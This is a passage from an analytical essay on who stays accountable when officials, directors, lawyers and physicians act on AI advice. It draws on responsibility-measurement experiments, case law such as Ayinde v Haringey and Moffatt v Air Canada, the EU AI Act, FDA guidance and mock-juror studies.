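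An official might read the data every night, work out the expected costs and be ready to reject a bad recommendation, but work with a system that happens to make no mistakes that year. This careful official always agrees with the system and scores 0. An official who ignores the screen and tosses a coin scores 1, which in the model means being fully responsible for the decisions. Yet only the careful official has what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, because only that official's way of deciding responds to reasons.

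Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure the person's unique contribution, and the careful official contributed nothing that year that the system would not have done alone. This is true, and a city deciding whether to pay for a human check would want to know it. But the score depends on which cases happened to come up. Suppose a tester planted errors in ten out of every 100 recommendations, split evenly between the two kinds. The careful official would reject all ten and score 0.47, while an official who approves everything would still score 0. (The tester would have to use past storms, or intercept the orders before anyone acted on them.)

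A low score is therefore a reason to go through the six checks. If the official passes them, accountability stays with the official, however rarely they disagree with the system. If not, part of it belongs with the people who arranged the work, even if the system's advice is terrible.

### When people add too much

The ideal person in the model relies on a system exactly as much as they should, but real people don't always do so. In Douer and Meyer's (2019) *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality-control inspectors. They saw rectangles of different lengths and had to reject the defective items, which tended to be longer. A red or green square showed how a computer system had classified each item. The students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for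 accepting a defective one.

The researchers made the task easy for half the students and hard for the others by varying how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each student worked with two systems, a strong one that was right 87% of the time and a weak one that was right 69%. The first 50 items with each system were practice, and the next 50 counted.

| Student | System | Share predicted by the model | Measured share |
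|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except when weak students had a strong system. These students contributed far more than the 12% the model predicted, which made their decisions worse. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and go by the colour of the square. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that the students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's.

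In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two strong systems. One was set to miss almost no defects, so it also flagged 65% of the good items, and only about half of its red squares were right. The model predicted that students would contribute 73% with this system, and they contributed 85%. The other system weighed the two kinds of error as the students were supposed to. The model again predicted 12% for that system, and the students contributed 43%.

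Organisations should therefore not aim for the largest possible human share. An official who overrides good advice to prove that they are needed has more influence but makes worse decisions. Douer and Meyer warn of this and of the opposite reaction, in which people who feel they make no difference stop trying. They cite a well-known example of a weapons operator alone in a room who presses a button to authorise firing every time a light comes on. A human formally approves every shot, but the operator has no other information and so makes no real decision.

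Students' ratings of their contribution followed the measured shares fairly closely. On a seven-point scale, weak students rated their contribution 2.5 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one. But students' opinion of the system influenced these ratings more than their actual contribution did. So an official who tells the council "I hardly made a difference" may mostly be expressing admiration for the system.

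The students also rated whether a human who uses such a system "remains responsible for the classification process". Agreement averaged 5.9 with the weak system. With the strong one, it averaged 5.0 among strong students and 4.3 among weak ones, still slightly above the middle of the scale. Many students apparently thought a person could contribute little and remain responsible, although the question didn't define "responsible".

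Most of the participants were engineering students, and they got immediate feedback on a simple task. Officials rarely learn whether a bridge they closed would have survived if left open. The score is also an average, and Douer and Meyer say it can't be used to judge a single past event. A reviewer judging the decision on the night of the storm would have to rely on the checks instead.

### Feeling responsible

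How responsible people feel is also a poor guide to how much control they had. In *Don't blame me*, the experiment where a simulated AI system greyed out unsafe actions, 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone running into ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

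People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. They also felt they had played less of a part in causing the crash and had understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. Accuracy improved only when a single action was left, so cutting the options from six to two brought no detectable gain in safety.

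The paper's finding about people's own responsibility is much firmer than its account of how responsible they thought the AI system was, which is inconsistent. According to the abstract, participants' judgments of the system did not change with the number of actions, but the results section reports a statistically significant overall effect and a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. The text doesn't make clear which of these two groups held the AI more responsible. Ratings of the system's developer did not differ significantly.

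Neither the participants with six actions nor those with one could have prevented the final crash, but those with six felt more responsible for it. Their feeling seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have rather than how much control they had. Some may also have been thinking of earlier crashes they could have avoided. Either way, an official's guilt is weak evidence that they could have saved the bridge.

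An option to reject a system's advice isn't always a real alternative. Participants chose "reject all" in under 2% of decisions, probably because it couldn't save the drone. The researchers call options like this pseudo-choices. They argue that if a system offered one suitable action and one unsuitable one, oversight would be ineffective and holding the person morally responsible would be unreasonable. A "reject" button that leaves the bridge open would also be a pseudo-choice.

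### What to arrange and record beforehand

An organisation that wants an official to answer for a decision has to provide real control before the storm, since it can't be added afterwards. For the control room, this would mean:

- giving the official written authority to close the bridge, and keeping a crew ready to do it
- showing the estimate, the date of the data and what the calculation leaves out next to the recommendation
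- setting the number of cases by how long a proper check takes
- having officials practise without the system, and testing them with planted errors
- reviewing approvals and rejections by the same standard, whatever the weather did afterwards

The city may not need more staff to do this. If 190 of the 200 recommendations are routine and take five seconds each, they take about 16 of the current 67 minutes. That leaves about five minutes for each of the other ten. Someone then has to set the rule for which recommendations are routine, and that person should answer for the rule if the bridge ends up on the wrong list.

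Douer and Meyer also suggest giving operators regular feedback on the system's performance, their own performance and how much they contribute. This could help people like the weak students, who trusted themselves too much, but the feedback has to include the system's mistakes as well as its successes.

For important decisions, the official should write down their own view before seeing the recommendation, so that a reviewer can tell whether the advice changed their mind. The entry can be short: "21:40. Own view: close, because of the inspector's report. System: 2%, keep open, report not included. Decision: close." An official could write ten of these in a shift, but not 200.

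The system can log the rest automatically, including what was on the screen, which options were available, which data it used and how long the official had to decide. The time of each entry matters because everyone will remember the forecast less reliably after the damage. If the official asked for more time or data and a manager refused, the log should include the request, the refusal and the manager's name.

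## How the law treats those who rely on advice and those who give it

The log of what the official knew, and when, would also be evidence in court. A court decides a narrower question than the council does, namely whether someone must pay compensation or suffer a penalty. The answer depends on the country and the profession, so a rule that protects company directors in Delaware does not protect a solicitor in London.

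### Directors who rely on experts

In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business. The state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes making business decisions as both a power and a duty of the board. Under a separate rule, section 141(e), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees, committees and outside experts. According to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), directors who rely on an expert must do so in good faith and believe that the advice is within the expert's professional competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care.

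The advice doesn't have to be right for the defence to apply. A board that follows a reputable bank's valuation can have full protection even if the valuation proves far too high, but a board has none if it never read the valuation, however good, because it did not rely on it. The defence therefore depends on how well the directors used the advice, and good advice helps them mainly by giving them something reasonable to rely on. The defence protects directors only from liability. The decision is still the board's under section 141(a), and shareholders who dislike it can demand an explanation and vote the directors out.

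In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's large severance package, the Delaware Supreme Court set out how shareholders can defeat directors' defence that they relied on an expert. Shareholders can show, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that the board missed something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. A similar rule would make it hard for the bridge official who had read about the cracks to use this defence.

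The best-known case in which the defence failed is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The board of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting that included a 20-minute talk by its chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom. The directors had no valuation study. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but he had calculated whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. It said the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that a report must at least be about the question the board has to decide.

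The price was about 48% above the last market price, so the shareholders had not done badly, but the court objected to how the board had decided. Delaware responded the next year by letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Many directors who rely blindly on advice today would therefore not have to pay, though the exemption has nothing to do with the advice.

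Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance on advice is reasonable only if the director acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on the company's finance staff and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, who had all missed the error. The Federal Court held that the directors had still breached their duties, because they knew about the debts and anyone with that knowledge and a basic grasp of accounting should have noticed the mistake when reading the accounts.

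The advisers in *Healey* were competent, and the directors had good reason to trust them in general. But approving the accounts was the board's own task. The court expected the directors to compare the accounts with what they already knew, not to redo the audit. The penalties were light. The court declared that the non-executive directors had broken the law but did not fine them.

An AI system fits awkwardly into both statutes. Section 141(e) requires an expert to be a "person", so a Delaware director who asked a chatbot for a valuation would struggle to claim protection for relying on an expert. If the company's finance officer had used the same chatbot, checked the result and presented a report, the director would have a much better case, because the report would come from an officer.

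### Lawyers who file what an AI system invents

Courts have been strict with lawyers who rely on AI for legal research because a lawyer, unlike a company director, can check the advice in minutes. The main English ruling is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together.

In one case, a junior barrister named Sarah Forey cited five non-existent cases in a claim about emergency housing. She also wrote that the law required the council to house her client, when the statute says that it "may". A judge ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. She denied using AI to find the cases, and the High Court did not settle whether she had. It concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and falsely denied it. Either would be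 contempt of court. The court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so inexperienced and there were questions about her supervision, but it referred her to her regulator.

Forey argued that the legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to the wrong label on a tin with the right product inside. The court said this missed the point entirely. A lawyer who cites a case vouches that it exists, so being right about the law would not have excused her.

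In the other case, a man claiming £89.4 million from a bank had used AI tools for legal research, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, copied the results into a witness statement. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of those carried the name of the judge hearing the application. The client took the blame and tried to clear his solicitor. The court accepted the client's apology but held that his errors did not absolve the solicitor, who had a professional responsibility to check the citations.

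Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court saw no difference between this duty and that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work. It also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure lawyers comply.

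The court found that a paralegal who had sent the council a misleading email about the fake cases was not at fault, because the barrister had drafted it and the paralegal's supervisor had approved it. The court did refer the supervising solicitor to his regulator, because he should have done more once the council had told him plainly that the cases did not exist.

Courts elsewhere have taken a similar view but imposed different penalties. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers at a California firm did not check research that other lawyers had sent them. When the judge questioned two citations, they removed them but refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it.

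Later that year, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring anyone. She removed three lawyers from the case, including two who had not used the AI tool but had put their names to the filings without checking them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented. It refused to award legal costs to the other side, who had not noticed the fakes.

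Checking whether a case exists takes no expert judgment, so the courts in these rulings did not have to decide how far a lawyer may trust AI on a question that has no quick check.

### What a reasonably careful physician would do

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient who sues a physician in the United States or Germany generally has to prove the usual elements of negligence. Courts used to judge whether a physician had breached the duty of care largely by customary practice. They now look more flexibly at what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, given the knowledge and resources available. In English law, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that their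 opinion must withstand logical analysis.

The circumstances include the AI recommendation and any information the physician has that the system lacks. For example, a competent physician would reject a recommended standard dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body if that morning's blood test, not yet in the system, showed that the patient's kidneys were failing.

Cases are harder when an AI system recommends something unusual. Tacconelli and colleagues report that legal scholars worry that courts favour standard care, so physicians may be reluctant to follow AI advice that departs from it, even when it would be better for the patient. Experiments with mock jurors have cast doubt on this fear. Countries also differ in who decides whether a physician acted carefully. In the United States, it is usually a lay jury that has heard competing experts hired by each side. German courts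 appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the matter. Courts in the two countries could therefore disagree about whether the same decision to follow the same advice was careful.

### When the adviser must pay

In English law, an adviser can owe a duty of care even to someone who is not a client, as the House of Lords established in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a customer could pay its bills, and the customer's bank replied that the customer was good for its ordinary business. The customer collapsed, and the agency lost over £17,000. The judges held that people with special skill who take on responsibility for a statement can be liable if they make it carelessly and someone reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had written that it gave the information "without responsibility".

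Legislation since *Hedley Byrne* has limited disclaimers of liability for negligence. An English business generally has to show that a disclaimer was reasonable before it can rely on it, so a line saying "AI can make mistakes" might not protect an AI company.

A careless adviser is not liable for every loss that follows from the advice. Lord Hoffmann explained why with an example in the case known as SAAMCO (1996). The UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017) calls it one of the most celebrated legal parables of modern times. A mountaineer asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor examines it carelessly and pronounces it fit. The mountaineer then goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor's mistake is a cause of the injury, but the doctor is not liable for it, because the mountaineer asked only about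 his knee and was himself responsible for the other risks of climbing.

SAAMCO was about valuers who overvalued property before prices crashed. Suppose a valuer carelessly says that a building is worth £1,000,000 when it is worth £700,000. A lender relies on this figure and lends £800,000, the borrower defaults, and after the crash the building sells for only £300,000. The lender has lost £500,000, ignoring interest and costs. The valuer owes at most £300,000, the amount of the overvaluation. If the building had been worth £300,000 more, the lender would still have lost the other £200,000 by lending into a falling market.

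In *Hughes-Holland*, Richard Gabriel lent a friend £200,000, believing that the money would pay for developing a disused heating tower. His solicitors carelessly left a statement in the loan documents that it would, although most of the money was going to pay off a bank. Gabriel lost nearly all of it and would never have made the loan if he had known. The UK Supreme Court accepted that the development would have failed anyway, because £200,000 was nowhere near enough to complete it. Gabriel would have lost his money even if the statement had been true, so he recovered nothing. The court held that someone who only supplies material for a client's own, broader assessment is not legally responsible for the client's decision.

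### Supplying information and guiding the decision

Lord Hoffmann distinguished between supplying information and advising someone what to do, and lawyers then spent years arguing about which category a case belonged to. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), the UK Supreme Court told them to ask instead what the advice was for. A court now identifies the risk the adviser's duty was supposed to guard against, then decides whether the loss came from that risk.

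The building society wanted to offer mortgages to older borrowers and use contracts called swaps to protect itself against changes in interest rates. The swaps made its accounts look volatile, and lenders with volatile accounts have to hold more capital. In 2006 its accountants, Grant Thornton, wrongly told it that an accounting method called hedge accounting would solve the problem. When they discovered the mistake in 2013, the society was short of capital and had to end the swaps early, which cost it over £32 million, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary.

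Grant Thornton had not advised on whether the swaps were a good investment. The society's managers had decided that themselves, and two lower courts had dismissed the claim for the cost of ending the swaps. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the accountants had known that the society was asking about hedge accounting to find out whether it could afford its plan, and the loss came from the risk that it could not. The accountants would not have been liable for a loss caused by the bankruptcy of a bank on the other side of a swap. The court also halved the damages because the managers had been overambitious in matching swaps to mortgages. New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021) put the final sum at £13.4 million, which implies a loss of about £26.8 million before the reduction, somewhat less than the headline cost.

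In the main judgment, Lords Hodge and Sales rejected the distinction between information and advice as a starting point, but they still described a spectrum. At one end, the adviser contributes a small part of what the client considers. At the other, the adviser guides the whole decision-making process, and "the adviser's responsibility extends to the decision". New Law Journal therefore went a little too far when it said in a 2026 review that the ruling had swept the distinction away. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but preferred to ask whether what was wrong with the advice had caused the loss. The majority feared that this would encourage lawyers to invent elaborate hypothetical scenarios in which the advice had been correct.

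Suppose English law applied to the bridge, and a human engineer carelessly reported the river level as a metre lower than it was. With the right figure, the official would have closed the bridge at a cost of $50,000 and avoided the $1,000,000 of damage, so the mistake cost the city $950,000. What the engineer owes depends on what the city asked her to do and on what damaged the bridge.

| Cause of the damage | City asked only for the river level | City asked her to guide the whole decision |
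|---|---|---|
| Flood water | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| A lorry that the wind blew into the supports | Nothing | $950,000 |

The lorry would not have been there if the bridge had been closed, so the engineer's mistake helped cause the damage in both rows. But someone who agreed only to measure the river did not take on responsibility for protecting the city from the wind. If the official had also ignored the inspector's report about the cracks, a court could reduce the damages, as it did for the building society. Halving them would leave $475,000.

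The damages an adviser owes can depend on the question they were asked. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a woman asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly reassured her. Her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia. The UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable for the costs of the haemophilia but not the autism, because the consultation had been about the gene. Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence* gives the agreed sums as £1.6 million for the haemophilia alone and £9 million for both conditions.

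Even when an adviser's responsibility extends to the decision, she is liable only if she was negligent. If the engineer had measured the river properly and given reasonable advice, she would owe nothing in any version of the case. This is consistent with the argument that accountability stays with whoever decides, because the law can make an adviser pay for bad advice without treating her as the person who gave the order.

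### Companies that advise through software

A company cannot avoid this kind of liability by saying its chatbot gave the advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give refunds after the trip. Air Canada refused the claim and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

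The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Although Moffatt chose to buy the ticket, the airline had to pay for the misleading advice he relied on.

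People who buy an AI system from a developer usually have a contract, and what they can claim depends heavily on its terms. If the supplier sold the bridge system as a river forecast, the city would find it harder to claim for the lorry than if the supplier had promised a system for deciding when to close bridges.

Someone with no contract may be able to sue under product liability law. A new European Union directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A driver hurt on the bridge could sue under the directive, but the city could not use it to recover the cost of repairs, because it does not cover property used only for professional purposes.

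### When others treat a score as the decision

A company can also call its output advice when the output is effectively the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. It argued that it made no decisions because the banks chose whom to lend to, though the banks could reply that they did not calculate the scores.

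The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection. The bank could not tell them how the score was produced because it did not know, and they could not use the rules on automated decisions against the agency that had produced it.

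The ruling adds duties for the agency and leaves the bank just as responsible for refusing the loan, so an applicant can hold both to account. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people subject to such decisions can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data.

The SCHUFA case depended on how the banks used the score, not on whether the score was accurate. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation about a person could count as the decision if officials nearly always approve it, even though a named person gives each approval. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. The control-room official with 20 seconds and no data would not meet that standard.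 However, the GDPR covers decisions about people, so it would not apply to a bridge closure.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides the work of keeping a person in control between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment and lending and those that serve as safety components in managing road traffic. The bridge system might fall into this last group.

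Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A screen that showed only "keep it open" would make most of this very difficult.

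Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A city that let the system run on last year's river levels would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

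These duties cover much of what real control requires, but Article 26 does not mention how much time officials need to review each recommendation. A city could train its officials, give them written authority to refuse, and still send them a recommendation every 20 seconds. A regulator could argue that this fails to give them the necessary support, or that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, but the Act would be clearer if it addressed review time explicitly.

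Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them shortly before that date. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or traffic management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until the duties start, a city that ignored both articles would not be breaking the AI Act, though it might still be negligent under national law.

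### Decision support in American medicine

The United States uses the boundary between advice and decision to settle which medical software needs regulation. Under a 2016 federal law, software that supports a physician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
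- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, as opposed to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is a legal version of the demand for reasons. A program that recommends a drug may avoid regulation as a device if it shows the guideline, the patient data it used and any missing information. If it gives the same recommendation without showing the basis, it is regulated however accurate it is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would examine accuracy if the software needed approval.

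The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options went beyond supporting the physician's judgment. Under the revised version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This seems sensible, because a physician can examine the reasons for one recommendation as well as for three, and adding bad options would not give them any more control.

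Under the guidance, the FDA is also likely to treat software for emergency decisions as a device, because a physician may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if the software displays all of it. The guidance doesn't settle who is liable if the patient is harmed. A physician who follows an alarm from an approved device must still meet the ordinary standard of care, and a court would ask what a competent physician could have done in the few seconds available.

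## How people assign blame after AI advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge a physician who has received advice from an AI system. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, matched to the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

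Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability, but someone who gave a 4 might still vote for either verdict.

Tacconelli and colleagues used the same story in 2023 with US and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with German physicians. They asked the laypeople to imagine being jurors and the physicians to imagine being the medical expert in the case. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians. The table gives the average ratings from both papers, arranged by the dose the patient received.

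| Who rated the physician | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The published average for physicians who read about a nonstandard dose with the AI's agreement is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

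### Agreement with the AI as a defence

In 2020, the physician's rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the patient received. It was 0.68 points higher when the physician gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI agreed. The American ratings from 2023 follow the same pattern, with smaller differences of 0.42 and 0.29 points.

A physician who accepted standard advice followed both the AI and ordinary practice, and was rated higher than one who rejected it and went against both (5.45 against 4.74 in 2023). When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the physician had to go against either the AI or ordinary practice. Americans in 2023 rated accepting that advice 5.16 and rejecting it 5.03, not a significant difference. These ratings do not support legal scholars' fears about following unusual AI advice.

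Tobia and colleagues found no sign that the averages combined two groups of participants, one that cared only about the AI's advice and one that cared only about standard practice. The ratings formed a single cluster in each version, and 77% of participants rated the importance of both considerations at or above the midpoint.

German adults gave somewhat more weight to the standard dose and less to the AI's advice. German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. The evidence from the physicians supports only an effect of the AI's advice, because the statistical interaction that would show an effect of standard practice was not significant. Tacconelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that physicians, like laypeople, consider both. With 248 physicians, the study could easily have missed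 a modest effect of standard practice. The physicians came from four university hospitals and may have had less experience of court work than the experts whom German judges appoint.

It is not clear that any of these people made a mistake. If an approved system agrees with a physician, the physician has some reason to be more confident, and jurors can fairly take that into account. They would be wrong to give the same credit to a physician for agreeing with a system that the physician had good reason to distrust. Neither experiment varied the system's quality, so neither shows whether jurors would make that mistake.

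The experiments can't reveal outcome bias either, because the patient was harmed every time. When a physician rejected the AI's dose and the patient was harmed, participants could easily have assumed that the AI was right. Tobia and colleagues themselves describe the rejected advice as correct. Some of the penalty for rejecting advice may therefore come from hindsight. To test this, researchers would need a version in which the physician rejects the advice and the patient recovers.

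Exclusions are another weakness. Tobia and colleagues removed about a third of the participants who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions. That left 761 people who had read about a physician accepting the advice but only 595 who had read about one rejecting it. Random assignment should have produced groups of similar size, so the questions were probably harder in the rejection versions, and the remaining participants may have differed between groups. However, an analysis that included everyone gave the same results. Tacconelli and colleagues analysed only about half of the US adults who took part.

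Both papers also rely on one story about one drug, and neither includes the opposing experts or group discussion of a real trial. The effect of the AI's agreement was about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the difference may also be due to the two teams recruiting participants through different companies.

### When the AI was right and the radiologist was not

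Tobia and colleagues included an AI system in every version, so their results can't show whether physicians would be blamed less without one. A later experiment about radiologists included a group that read nothing about AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in one of two cases. One case involved a stroke patient's brain, and the other involved a patient who later died after a radiologist missed a chest abnormality. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes five conditions, one without AI and four in which an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too.

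Participants considered the radiologist more to blame for missing something that the AI had found. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, warned that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the same thing without AI.

Blaming the radiologist more after a correct alarm can be fair, because the alarm gave them a better chance of reaching the right conclusion. How much better depends on how often the system's alarms are false. If 95 of every 100 are false, a radiologist who looks carefully and finds nothing has good reason to discount the alarm, but if only five are false, the radiologist should look again.

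Jurors seem to take the quality of the advice into account when they know the AI's error rates. According to Penn State, telling them those rates lowered their perception of the radiologist's liability. No other experiment here comes closer to varying the quality of the advice, and people responded sensibly. Without the error rates, jurors may have thought that any competent person would have believed an alarm that proved correct.

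The same researchers then tested whether jurors' judgments depended on how many times the radiologist read the scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case they used, in which the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Nearly 300 mock jurors took part, in two groups, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, although the conclusion and the injury were the same.

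The outcome never changed, so this difference is not outcome bias. Jurors may have taken the second reading as a sign of care, which it is if the radiologist really looked again. If a hospital added a second reading of only ten seconds, mainly to impress juries, jurors would be wrong to be lenient, and the experiment can't show whether they would notice.

### Punishing someone who followed bad advice

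In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had people pay to punish a stranger's decision, rather than rate it for free. They first asked 51 people and the language model GPT-4 to write advice for or against a selfish choice. Sixty other people, some of whom had read advice, then chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions.

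The main experiment measured how others judged these choices. A representative sample of 633 US adults served as evaluators, and each considered ten combinations of advice and choice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker. The points were worth money, and the researchers carried out the decisions of a randomly chosen 10% of evaluators.

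| What the decision-maker had read | Average points spent to punish a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Averaged over human and AI advisers, selfish advice reduced punishment by 1.07 points, or about a fifth, and generous advice increased it by 0.71 points. Both effects were small, about 0.18 and 0.12 standard deviations. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference.

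Evaluators may have been lenient partly to reward decision-makers for following advice. They punished generous choices slightly more when the decision-maker had ignored selfish advice (2.2 points) than when there was no advice (1.9 points). But following advice reduced punishment by 1.78 points for selfish choices and only 0.50 points for generous ones, so rewarding people for following advice doesn't explain all of the leniency.

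The decision-makers knew exactly what each option would pay, and the advice encouraged them without reducing their control over the choice. If encouragement is no excuse, the evaluators made a modest error, because they reduced the punishment by only about a fifth. Someone who thinks persuasion makes a choice less fully one's own could defend that reduction. The harsher punishment of people who ignored generous advice is easier to defend, because they had just read a case for the option they rejected.

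Evaluators knew which option the advice favoured but did not read it, so the experiment can't show whether people blame a decision-maker less for following well-argued advice than for following poor advice. They also had no way to punish the adviser. In a separate question, they divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. For generous advice, the averages were 37.5 and 35.0. Leib and colleagues call these results exploratory, and a gap of about two points in 100 matters little in practice.

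### Dividing responsibility with an AI teammate

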